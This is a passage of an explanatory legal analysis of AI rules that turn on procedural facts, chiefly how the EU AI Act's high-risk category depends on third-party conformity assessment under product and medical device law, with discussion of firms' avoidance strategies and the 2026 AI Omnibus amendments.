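# AI Rules Triggered by Procedure: Market Placement, Third-Party Review, Route to Market and Training Compute

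## What a procedural trigger is and why lawmakers use one

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to a system because of an event in its history: a company sold it, an outside body had to review it, or its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it. What the system can do and how badly it could hurt someone often have only an indirect effect on whether the law applies.

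Suppose a hospital in the European Union writes software that looks for tumours in chest scans, and runs it only on its own patients. EU medical device law exempts such in-house software from most of its requirements if, among other conditions, the hospital does not pass it to another institution and no equivalent device is on the market, according to the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2023). The hospital still needs a quality management system, but no outside reviewer takes part, as Team-NB, the reviewers' association, confirms in *When would a notified body be involved in relation to in-house devices*. Now suppose the hospital licenses the code to a company, which sells it to clinics across Europe. If the software falls into device class IIa or higher, an independent organisation must assess it before it is sold, and that requirement makes it a "high-risk AI system" under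 the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Guidance from MDCG (2025) classifies the sold version as high-risk but not the in-house version.

The code is the same in both cases, but selling it means that more patients depend on it and that the doctors who use it did not help to build it. Applying the rule does not require counting patients, though, so one sale to one small clinic has the same legal effect as a thousand sales.

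A legal obligation's *trigger* is the fact that makes it apply. A *procedural trigger* is a fact about how somebody made, reviewed, described, sold or used a system, not about the system's capability or hazard. Such a rule can leave out a hazardous system because the trigger is absent (a *coverage gap*) or catch a harmless one because the trigger is present (*over-inclusion*). *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) tests legal definitions for much the same two errors, and finds that definitions of particular techniques, uses or capabilities do better than definitions of "AI" itself.

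A rule can also test hazard or capability directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, gives the example of American law on children's products, which limits lead to 100 parts per million in any accessible part, as measured by a laboratory. AI law has few tests of this kind, but the EU added one in July 2026, when the AI Omnibus regulation amended the AI Act to ban systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers a system whose design, training or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless it has adequate safeguards. To apply that test, an authority has to look at what the system produces. The ban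 still applies to suppliers only when they market the system or put it into service, so a procedural fact remains part of the rule.

### Why legislators choose procedural facts

Timing is probably the most important reason. A developer can estimate training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) before training starts, because it needs the figure for its budget. Test results exist only once the developer has built the model, and effects on society appear only after people have used it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that some duties have to apply early, and that a rule about governing training data is hard to impose on a developer who learns only after release that it applies.

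Procedural triggers are also often easy to check. An inspector can establish from an invoice or a certificate that a product is on sale, but testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI risks well, cost and compute may be the only workable proxies. The argument is strongest for light duties such as registration, because a developer loses little by registering a model that turns out to be harmless. Rules that restrict how anyone may deploy a model would call for careful cost-benefit analysis, and a crude trigger may be a poor basis for them.

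Some procedural facts are hard to check, however. Outsiders can sometimes repeat a risk evaluation, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes, but verifying training compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources, and the size of a training data set may be impossible to observe from outside.

Firms want to know in advance whether a law covers them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds a simple and clean solution, "albeit imprecise", and much the same is true of triggers based on sale or outside review. A firm can plan around these triggers more easily than around a regulator's future opinion of how dangerous its product is. But a threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because it applies at a single point while most risks rise gradually.

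The same quality helps a regulator in court. It can prove a sale with documents, but proving that a model could help someone attack a power grid takes expert evidence about tests, which the firm can challenge because experts have not settled which evaluations deserve trust. This advantage is smaller while the legal terms are new, since two sides may agree on every detail of a transaction and still argue over whether it amounts to "placing on the market". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) say that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

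### Where procedure and hazard overlap

The line between the two kinds of trigger is not sharp. Training compute is a fact about how a developer made a model, but legislators use it only as a proxy for what the model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and its size, training data and training compute. How well the proxy works is disputed. When Newsom vetoed a California bill with a compute threshold in 2024, he contrasted the cost and computation behind a model with the system's actual risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong. It defines frontier AI by performance, counting any model or system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks.

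Device classes reflect hazard more closely still. The law firm Cuatrecasas points out that where EU law requires outside review of a product, the legislators for that sector must already have concluded that its risk calls for one. According to RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products*, a device's class under medical law determines whether its AI counts as high-risk, but high-risk status under the AI Act does not raise the device's class. The AI Act's trigger is procedural here, but it relies on a judgment of risk that other legislators made earlier and for their own purposes, so it can be no better than that judgment. Procedural triggers therefore vary a good deal in how closely they reflect hazard, from the mere sale of a product, which reflects it least, to a device class, which reflects it fairly closely.

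### The vocabulary of EU product law

The AI Act takes most of its working terms from the rules behind the CE marking on toys, machinery and medical equipment. *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) sets out the general pattern. A manufacturer draws up technical documentation, assesses the product or has someone else assess it, and uses the marking to declare that the product meets the law. The European Commission's handbook to these rules, the Blue Guide, is not binding, but *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, describes it as key to interpreting them.

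The company that sells the tumour software is its *provider* because it developed the system, or had someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. It would be the provider even if it gave the software away. *Placing on the market* means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A clinic that uses the software on its patients is a *deployer*, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

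*Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for first use directly to the deployer, or for the provider's own use. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own loan officers and never sells it has therefore put it into service. So has the hospital in the opening example. Its system avoids high-risk status because device law does not require outside review of in-house devices; the lack of a sale would not have been enough by itself.

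*Intended purpose* is the use that the provider specifies for the system in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because the provider writes these texts, it has a good deal of influence over its product's legal classification. American device law has a similar concept, "intended use".

*Conformity assessment* is the procedure by which a manufacturer or provider shows that a product meets the legal requirements. The firm may do this alone for some products, but others require a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out such assessments. A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that, once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, gives firms that follow it a presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers.

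The AI Act uses these terms to sort AI into categories. It prohibits some practices and places its main duties on high-risk systems, which Article 6 divides into two groups. The first is products that fall under listed EU safety laws and need outside review. The second is systems for certain uses in eight sensitive areas, such as education, unless the provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk and documents why. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and the rest have few obligations. General-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their products, have separate rules. These are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models already apply, and most transparency duties have applied since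 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

### Avoision

If a duty depends on a fact that a firm controls, the firm may change that fact to escape the duty. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study how this might happen under the AI Act. They call it *avoision*, an older legal term for behaviour between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. The compliance cost gives a firm good reason to escape the duties, and the fines give it good reason to do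 so without breaking the law.

Yew and colleagues count conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. The hospital with its in-house software is not engaged in avoision, because legislators wrote the exemption for hospitals in its position. Intent is harder to judge in other cases, because the AI Act aims both to protect people and to promote innovation, and a firm that arranges its work to escape a duty can often claim to be serving the second aim.

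The paper sorts the possible moves by what the firm is trying to escape. A firm may try to leave the law's scope, for instance by running a model outside the EU and having a person there turn its output into a decision that affects people in Europe. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) describes a similar coverage gap in EU rules on seeds. Producers facing strict controls on crops altered with recombinant DNA instead exposed seeds to radiation or mutagenic chemicals and bred from the useful mutants. The controls depended on the technique, so they did not cover these crops. Burk thinks the substitutes may well be riskier, since the mutations are random, and producers have had to withdraw some of them over raised levels of natural toxins.

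A firm may instead stay within the law's scope and claim an exemption. The AI Act exempts systems built and put into service solely for scientific research, and it does not clearly exclude commercial research. Yew and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the security writer Bruce Schneier, in which Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules.

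The most modest move is to put a product in a category with lighter rules. A company with a product for schools, a high-risk area, could present it as a general-purpose model that is useful in teaching. Chrysler did something similar with the PT Cruiser. American fuel-economy rules hold light trucks to a lower standard than passenger cars because a large pickup cannot match the fuel economy of a small saloon. The PT Cruiser was roughly the size of a compact car, but Chrysler designed it to qualify as a light truck. According to Northwood University, this gave it a target of 20.7 miles per gallon in 2000, compared with 27.5 for a passenger car.

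Yew and colleagues also credit Chrysler with importing vehicles as passenger cars and then removing the rear seats. They appear to have confused Chrysler with Ford, which did this with its Transit Connect van. Cargo vans carried a 25% import duty and passenger vans 2.5%. Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the customs service's classification of the vehicles as cargo vans. Ford then paid $365 million to settle allegations that it had misclassified and undervalued hundreds of thousands of vans, according to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M*. The imports began in 2009 and the settlement came in 2024, so a firm may wait many years to learn how the law classifies its product.

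These precedents come from other fields, and several are from outside the EU. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was still little documentation of firms avoiding the AI Act in this way, and that court rulings might make some of their scenarios implausible. Their taxonomy identifies the openings, but establishing whether firms use them requires separate evidence.

### Four questions for each trigger

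The more freely a firm can set the fact that triggers a rule, the more room it has for avoision. A provider writes its own statement of intended purpose, but it can change whether device law requires outside review only by changing the product or what it claims for the product.

A legal duty can't depend on a fact that becomes known only after the duty is due. Training compute can be estimated before training, so a rule can use that estimate to impose duties from the start. The number of users is known only after release, too late to determine which duties apply before then.

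If firms alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not, and outsiders will struggle to tell which of them decided honestly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws this lesson from New York.

Developers update software after they sell it, and customers adapt it. The AI Act calls a change a *substantial modification* if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A deployer who makes such a change to a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties, which gives it a reason to steer a model with written prompts instead of retraining it, even where the effect is the same. The technology around the trigger also changes, so the California group wants lawmakers to be able to replace a metric as well as update its value.

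## EU product rules: high risk if outside review is required

The EU's safety laws for boilers, lifts, toys and radio equipment long predate its AI law, and they require more checking for some products than for others. Article 6(1) of the AI Act builds on these distinctions. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions, which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces. The first, in point (a), is that the provider intends the system as a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or that the system is itself such a product. The second, in point (b), is that the product "is required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment" under that law before it goes on the market or into service.

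Annex I lists laws and covers any product that falls within the scope of one of them. Section A contains laws that follow the common EU pattern for product rules, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. Section B contains other laws, such as those on cars and aircraft, and most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products under them. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so a new kind of product is covered only if legislators widen one of those laws or add another. AI that is not supplied with the product, such as a software update, an add-on or a remote service, can also be high-risk.

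### What counts as a safety component

An AI system is itself a product if a firm sells it separately, it has its own intended purpose, and a listed law regulates it directly. The tumour-detection software in the first section is an example. Most other AI in regulated products is a component, and it then matters whether it is a *safety* component. The AI Act defines that term itself, and its definition applies in every sector, even if the sector's own law defines the term differently.

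A component meets the definition if it has a safety function, such as a camera system that detects a person near an industrial robot and stops the machine. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of software that controls when a lift's doors close. The provider may have designed it to move passengers efficiently, but a malfunction could injure someone.

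The provider has much more control over the first test, which depends on the intended purpose the provider states. For the second test, an authority looks at the system's architecture and at what happens when it fails. This second test concerns hazard, though the rest of the trigger is procedural, and it blocks the simplest kind of avoision. A carmaker that describes its lane assistance as a comfort feature still has a safety component if the software could steer the car into a collision.

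The Commission says the second test requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure, and that financial loss or inconvenience is not enough. Harm to health includes psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry on with ordinary life, which could matter for products that talk to children.

The European Union amended this part of the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus. According to recital 7, the old definition of a safety component was not clear enough for providers and risked making more systems high-risk than the danger justified. The new Article 3(14) keeps both tests but adds that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of functions such as user assistance,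 performance optimisation and convenience, but Article 6(1b) removes that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

Article 6(1b) overrides Article 6(1a), so the change is smaller than it looks, and the lift-door software is still a safety component. The new wording may matter most where a failure threatens only property, because the definition refers to the health and safety "of persons or property", while Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". For example, Article 6(1a) appears to exclude an efficiency tool that could ruin a building's pipes without hurting anyone. Article 6(1b) may not reverse that exclusion unless a court reads the shorter phrase as short for the longer one.

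### Which procedures involve a notified body

The second condition depends on how the law covering the product organises conformity assessment. Decision No 768/2008 gives EU legislators eight main procedures to choose from, called modules A to H, some with variants. For each sector, legislators choose which modules a manufacturer may use, and the AI Act adopts their choice. The table is based on the European Commission's account of the modules.

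| Module | What it covers | Role of a notified body |
|---|---|---|
| A | Design and production | None: the manufacturer does the whole assessment |
| A1, A2 | Module A with added checks on production | A notified body, or the manufacturer's accredited in-house body, takes part in the production phase only |
| B | Design | Examines the design; a production module must follow |
| C | Production, after another module | None at this stage, but a notified body has taken part under the other module |
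| C1, C2, D, E, F | Production, after module B | Takes part in various aspects of production |
| D1, E1, F1, G, H, H1 | Design and production | Takes part in both phases |

The Commission's Blue Guide asks legislators to choose modules in proportion to the product's risk, and describes module A as suitable for simple, low-risk products. It also mentions other factors, such as the complexity of the design and whether a factory makes the product in large series or to order. A sector's choice of module therefore reflects judgments about both hazard and manufacturing.

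Some products need third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to anyone's safety, such as interference with other radio signals. Article 6(1c), a new provision in the AI Omnibus, makes the rule less over-inclusive by specifying that these products do not meet the second condition.

### Is a review still "required" if the manufacturer can avoid it?

Some laws allow module A only if the manufacturer meets a condition. For example, a toy manufacturer may assess certain toys without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise it must use one. According to the European Commission, the laws on machinery and radio equipment have similar arrangements for certain products or aspects of them.

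Suppose a firm makes a toy with an AI safety component and follows every relevant standard. Toy law does not oblige the firm to hire a notified body. The wording of Article 6(1) leaves unclear whether the toy still counts as a product that "is required" to undergo third-party assessment. If the toy does not count, its AI is not high-risk.

The Commission considers it high-risk. In paragraphs 50 to 59 of its draft, the Commission argues that a choice between modules gives manufacturers flexibility in how they prove compliance, but does not let them decide the risk class of their own AI. The decisive point for the Commission is that sector law requires enhanced scrutiny of the product before sale because of its possible effect on health, safety or other public interests. That scrutiny can be third-party assessment "or equivalent mechanisms", and the Commission counts self-assessment under mandatory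 harmonised standards as equivalent.

The Commission relies mainly on recital 15 of the new Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025). Under that recital, if a manufacturer can opt out of third-party assessment by applying standards, its choice "should not affect the classification as a high-risk AI system". The Commission applies the same reasoning to machinery, but cites no such recital for it.

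The wording of Article 6(1) only partly supports this reading. The article mentions third-party assessment but not equivalent mechanisms, and in ordinary language an assessment is not required if a manufacturer may lawfully skip it. The recital has no binding force of its own, and it belongs to a different law, the Toy Safety Regulation, which was adopted more than a year after the AI Act. That regulation does not apply fully until 1 August 2030, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *New EU Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 published* (2025). The AI Act's duties for products start two years earlier.

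But the literal reading has strange results. Two firms could make identical toys, one following the standards and the other using a notified body, and only the second would have a high-risk system. The first firm would avoid the AI Act's requirements on data and human oversight by following toy standards that may not cover either. A toy's status could also change as soon as the EU cites a new standard in its Official Journal.

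The AI Act itself contains a better argument for the Commission's conclusion. Article 43(3) sets a condition for manufacturers of high-risk systems who use standards to avoid third-party assessment. If using that option meant that the system was not high-risk, the condition would never apply. The 2024 version of the Act already contained this condition, and the AI Omnibus has strengthened the argument by adding that high-risk classification does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure. The Commission's conclusion is therefore probably right, even without the idea of "equivalent mechanisms".

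The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December. The Commission had extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, an article by the compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy. It will have to revise at least the part on safety components, because it wrote the draft before the AI Omnibus changed their definition.

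### High-risk without an outside reviewer

The toy firm now has a high-risk system, but it does not necessarily need anyone outside the firm to examine it. Under the new Article 43(3), high-risk classification "does not affect the choice of the conformity assessment procedure" that sector law gives manufacturers. They do not have to choose third-party assessment just because their product contains a high-risk AI system. Recital 20 of the AI Omnibus repeats the point.

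So the law can classify a system as high-risk because its product requires outside review in principle, even though the manufacturer can lawfully sell it without any. The system must still meet the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, which cover areas such as training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. Before the sale, only the manufacturer checks whether it does. A public authority might check later, as part of its surveillance of products already on the market.

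A toy manufacturer can choose self-assessment only if it applies harmonised standards for the AI as well as for the toy, and the AI standards must cover every requirement in Section 2. Where common specifications are available, which are technical rules adopted by the Commission, the manufacturer can use them in place of the AI standards. A manufacturer that has followed all the toy standards still cannot self-assess if there is no complete set of AI standards or common specifications to follow.

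This is currently the case. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The published standard covers quality management, which the Act deals with in Article 17, outside Section 2, so it doesn't meet any part of the condition.

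If the standards are still missing when the duties for products begin in August 2028, manufacturers of high-risk toys will need notified bodies after all. Fewer systems will get an outside review once the standards are available. Notified bodies that already work under a Section A law may assess AI for now if authorities have checked certain qualifications, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

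The standards will therefore determine much of what a self-assessing manufacturer has to do, but the public has a limited view of how they are written. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised concerns with the Commission about the openness of the organisations that write them, as described in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

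One part of Article 43(3) is hard to reconcile with this. It requires an assessment of the provider's quality management system under Annex VII, which describes an assessment by a notified body. On a strict reading, a notified body would have to examine the toy firm's management system even if nobody outside the firm examined the toy. Recital 20 suggests that the legislators did not intend this, since they wrote that a manufacturer can rely on standards to comply with both the product law and the AI Act. It would help if the final guidelines clarified this point.

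### Machinery moves to Section B

The AI Omnibus moves the EU's Machinery Regulation, but not its toy and lift rules, from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Legislators made this change because they expected the regulation to overlap with the AI Act and wanted simpler rules for machines that use AI.

The camera system that stops a robot when someone comes too close can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the classification now has few direct consequences. Besides Article 6(1), the only parts of the AI Act that apply in full to Section B products are an article on testing in real-world conditions and some closing provisions, most of which amend other laws. The requirements in Section 2, the provider's duties and Article 43(3) no longer apply directly to the camera system.

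The Commission has to restore much of this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given by a law. It must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect both the "relevant" requirements of Section 2 and the AI Act's articles on quality management, log keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act. The list does not include deployers' duties, so a factory that uses the camera system would not take on the duties that the AI Act places on deployers of other high-risk systems.

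These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's own duties for products begin. The Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if either asks for an extension. If the Commission is late, or if the Parliament or the Council objects, neither set of AI requirements will apply to AI in machinery, although the Machinery Regulation's general safety rules still will. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on those written for the AI Act.

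The Omnibus allows a milder version of this approach for the laws that stay in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where one of those laws already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit the matching requirements of the AI Act. The AI Act still applies to those products by default, and the Commission must justify each limit. Machinery, by contrast, is subject to the AI requirements only if the Commission adds them.

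### Four household products

A boiler, a heating app, a toy and a door lock show how the two conditions work together. The first two come from the European Commission's draft, and the others are based on its discussion of toys, smart locks and thermostats.

| AI system | Safety component? | Does product law require outside review for safety? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion optimiser in a gas boiler | Yes, if a failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or explosion | Yes | Yes |
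| Scheduler that learns when to heat a home | No: a failure means discomfort or a higher bill | Makes no difference | No |
| AI in a toy that could hurt a child if it fails | Yes | Yes, unless the manufacturer applies harmonised standards | Yes, even if the manufacturer applies them |
| AI in a smart lock or thermostat that could endanger someone if it fails | Yes | No: the manufacturer may assess safety alone | No |

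The combustion optimiser is meant to save gas, which is not a safety function, but it meets the failure test in boilers where a malfunction could poison the household. The second condition also holds, because the EU's Gas Appliances Regulation requires a notified body to examine the design of any appliance made in series. The scheduler could run on the same boiler without being high-risk, because its failure is not dangerous.

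The result for toys depends on what the AI does. The Commission says software that recommends music is not a safety component, but a toy that holds conversations is harder to classify. Under the Toy Safety Regulation, the safety assessment should consider risks to children's mental health where appropriate, and the Commission counts serious psychological trauma as harm. A toy that could traumatise a child when its language model misbehaves might therefore contain a safety component, although the draft does not discuss such a case. This matters because the Toy Safety Regulation has no specific requirements on AI hazards and leaves them to the AI Act. If the AI is not high-risk, the AI Act's main requirements do not apply either, leaving the general duty to make toys safe.

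A smart lock can be hazardous without being high risk under Article 6(1). For example, a lock that uses AI to recognise a house's residents might fail to let a child out during a fire. The Commission accepts in a footnote that smart locks and thermostats can endanger people, depending on their design and on who uses them, and that the AI in them can then be a safety component. In footnote 11, it explains that the Radio Equipment Directive allows manufacturers to use module A for safety without a notified body, even if they don't apply harmonised standards. Outside safety review is therefore never required, so the lock does not meet the second condition of Article 6(1). The draft does not state this result, but it follows from the two footnotes and the text of the article.

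The lock might still need a notified body because of how it uses radio frequencies, but under Article 6(1c) a review for that reason alone does not make it high-risk. The effect of a cybersecurity review is less certain, because Article 6(1c) applies only where the review is solely about risks other than health and safety, and a burglar who takes control of a lock can threaten both. An authority could therefore argue that some locks are high-risk, but it cannot test that argument until the duties begin in 2028.

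The lock still has to meet the safety requirements of the Radio Equipment Directive, but not the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This is not avoision, because the manufacturer has not changed the product or its description. The gap comes from the directive, which dates from 2014 and regulates the safety of a very wide range of radio products in the same way.

### The case for relying on sector law

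Reusing these older judgments still makes sense, because the officials who drafted a general law on AI could not realistically have studied how every product in Europe harms people. The European Commission also presents the two conditions as a way to keep low-risk products out of the high-risk category. Most AI in washing machines, televisions and refrigerators stays out because its failure would only inconvenience the owner.

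Manufacturers also benefit, because they already know which module applies to their product and can add the AI checks to their existing risk and quality management systems instead of building separate ones. The trigger is also fairly hard to manipulate. A gas boiler manufacturer, for example, cannot avoid outside review by changing how it markets the product, because the requirement applies to selling any gas appliance.

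The AI Act's weakness here is that it applies older judgments about whole products to a component. A lift may need outside review because it could fall, and its software then becomes high-risk too, even if the worst that software could do is let a door bump a passenger. Article 6(1c) does not help here, because the review of the lift is about safety. The lock has the opposite problem, since its law requires no outside review of safety, however much danger the AI adds. Legislators could close that gap by requiring such review in the Radio Equipment Directive, at least for locks, or by amending Article 6(1), but the Commission cannot close it with guidelines.

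## Medical software in the EU: the device class decides

EU law on medical devices makes finer distinctions than the Radio Equipment Directive. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers products from sticking plasters to pacemakers and puts each in one of four classes, based on its intended purpose and inherent risks. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), class I is low risk, class IIa low to medium, class IIb medium to high and class III high.

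A manufacturer can declare on its own that an ordinary class I device meets the law, but anything in class IIa or above needs review by a notified body. A separate regulation covers in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) and uses classes A to D in a similar way.

The AI Act reduces these gradations to a single distinction, between class I and class IIa or higher. Software that calculates a radiation dose and software that identifies a mild rash are both high-risk if both need a notified body, and they then have the same duties.

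### Rule 11

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR sets the class for software. Software is in class IIa if it provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

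That leaves very little for class I, because most medical software is meant to inform a decision about a patient. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, combines three degrees of influence on a decision with three degrees of seriousness in the patient's condition, and all nine combinations fall in class IIa or higher. The guidance's example of class I software is an app that calculates a user's fertile days to help her conceive.

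The German digital industry association Bitkom objects to this in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026). It argues that Rule 11 undermines the risk-based approach it was meant to serve and systematically pushes software into higher classes. That description is accurate, since MDCG itself expects most medical AI to be in class IIa or above, or in class B or above for in vitro diagnostics. The outside review also takes a long time. The European Commission counts 51 notified bodies for medical devices and 19 for in vitro diagnostics, and admits that a shortage of them created bottlenecks when the regulations took effect.

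### How the class becomes an AI Act category

In June 2025, MDCG and the AI Board, which represents the member states on AI matters, endorsed the question-and-answer document MDCG 2025-6. It includes a table showing which device classes meet the conditions for high-risk status under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. AI in class IIa, IIb and III devices meets them. So does AI in class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments, because these devices also need a notified body. AI in other class I devices does not meet the conditions.

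The table treats in vitro diagnostics the same way. Sterile class A tests and all tests in classes B to D are in the high-risk category, but non-sterile class A tests are not. The table also includes products that the MDR regulates even though they have no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, except for non-invasive ones in class I. The table is not exhaustive, and the guidance is not binding.

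For devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies examine the technical documentation of only a sample of a manufacturer's devices before they issue a certificate. The sample includes at least one device per category of devices in class IIa and one per generic group in class IIb. MDCG confirms that the same sampling applies to high-risk AI. A program can therefore be high-risk because its class requires outside review, even if the notified body has not examined that program's documentation.

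The sterile devices in the table are odd because their AI becomes high-risk for a reason unrelated to the software. For example, a company might make a class I motorised holder that keeps a patient's leg still during surgery and uses AI to limit the pressure on the leg. If the company sells the holder non-sterile, no notified body takes part and the AI is not high-risk. If it sells the same holder in sterile packaging, a notified body must check how the company achieves and maintains sterility, and the AI becomes high-risk. The MDR limits that check to sterility.

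The exception in Article 6(1c) for reviews unrelated to safety probably does not cover a sterility review, because infection is a risk to health. The manufacturer of a device with a measuring function might have a better argument, since that review is about metrology, but a false reading can also hurt a patient. Few products are likely to be affected, because software on its own cannot be sterile. But a decision about packaging would still require the holder's manufacturer to document its training data and keep logs.

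### Devices that a hospital makes for itself

MDCG's table has a single entry for in-house devices, which classifies them as not high-risk whatever their device class. A radiotherapy-planning program that a hospital writes for itself is therefore not high-risk, even though its failure could kill a patient, while a rash-recognition program sold by a company is. In addition to the limits described in the first section, the exemption does not cover manufacture on an industrial scale, and the AI Act's prohibitions still apply to hospitals.

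MDCG seems uneasy about the result. In a note to its answer, it refers to the "inherent possible risks" of in-house AI and promises further guidance on suitable requirements. Guidance can recommend safeguards to hospitals, but it cannot change which systems are high-risk under the law.

The answer may also be too broad, because MDCG reasons only from Article 6(1). Annex III of the AI Act separately lists sensitive uses, including systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. A hospital that builds such a triage system for its own staff has put it into service, and the device exemption does not remove it from that list. An authority could therefore treat the system as high-risk under Annex III despite the "no" in the table.

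### What manufacturers gain by changing the wording

The simplest way for a manufacturer to get a lower class is to claim less for its software. Under MDCG 2019-11, software that diagnoses a critical condition is in class III, while software that only informs the doctor's decision about the same condition is in class IIa. The lower class reduces the manufacturer's obligations under device law but does not change the software's status under the AI Act, because class IIa still needs a notified body.

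A manufacturer that wants to escape the high-risk duties has to go further and drop the medical purpose. The MDR does not treat lifestyle and well-being software as a medical device, nor general-purpose software, even when it is used in healthcare. A company could describe an app that detects irregular heartbeats as a fitness product that displays the user's pulse. If that description held, the app would lose its device class and therefore its link to Article 6(1). A general chatbot that answers questions about symptoms can be outside device law for the same reason, even if many people follow its advice.

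Whether this is avoision depends on what the company changes. Removing the heartbeat detector is ordinary product design, but keeping it and renaming it would defeat the purpose of the law. Authorities have some protection against renaming because they also consider advertising, so a disclaimer in the instructions won't help a company whose advertisements promise to find heart disease. Customers also discourage renaming, since a hospital that wants a diagnostic tool has little reason to buy software whose maker says it isn't one.

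### The proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of both device regulations, COM(2025) 1023. The Commission had found in an evaluation that the regulations made devices safer, but at "high and often disproportionate compliance costs". About 90% of the industry's more than 38,000 European companies are small or medium-sized. Two parts of the proposal could end AI Act duties for software that has not changed.

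One is a new version of Rule 11. RAPS reports that a Commission official said the aim was to match software classes more closely to clinical risk and to avoid up-classification. Commentators disagree on how much would change. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, the amendments are modest and largely confirm that almost all medical software belongs at least in class IIa. The vendor deGRANDSON expects the vast majority of this software to drop to class I, and the law firm Osborne Clarke discusses the amendments under the heading "Down-classification".

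DeGRANDSON presents its reading as good news for manufacturers, which is a reason for caution. But the Commission's stated aim would make little sense if no software moved to a lower class, so some programs would probably reach class I. Those programs would no longer need review by a notified body, so they would no longer meet the second condition of Article 6(1).

The other part would move the device regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I, as the AI Omnibus later did with machinery. Device classes would not change, and notified bodies would still review the same products. The AI would still be classified as high-risk, but the specific duties that apply to it would depend on later Commission acts, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains.

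The move to Section B would therefore remove only the AI duties, while a drop to class I would also remove the outside review of the device.

### The argument over Section B

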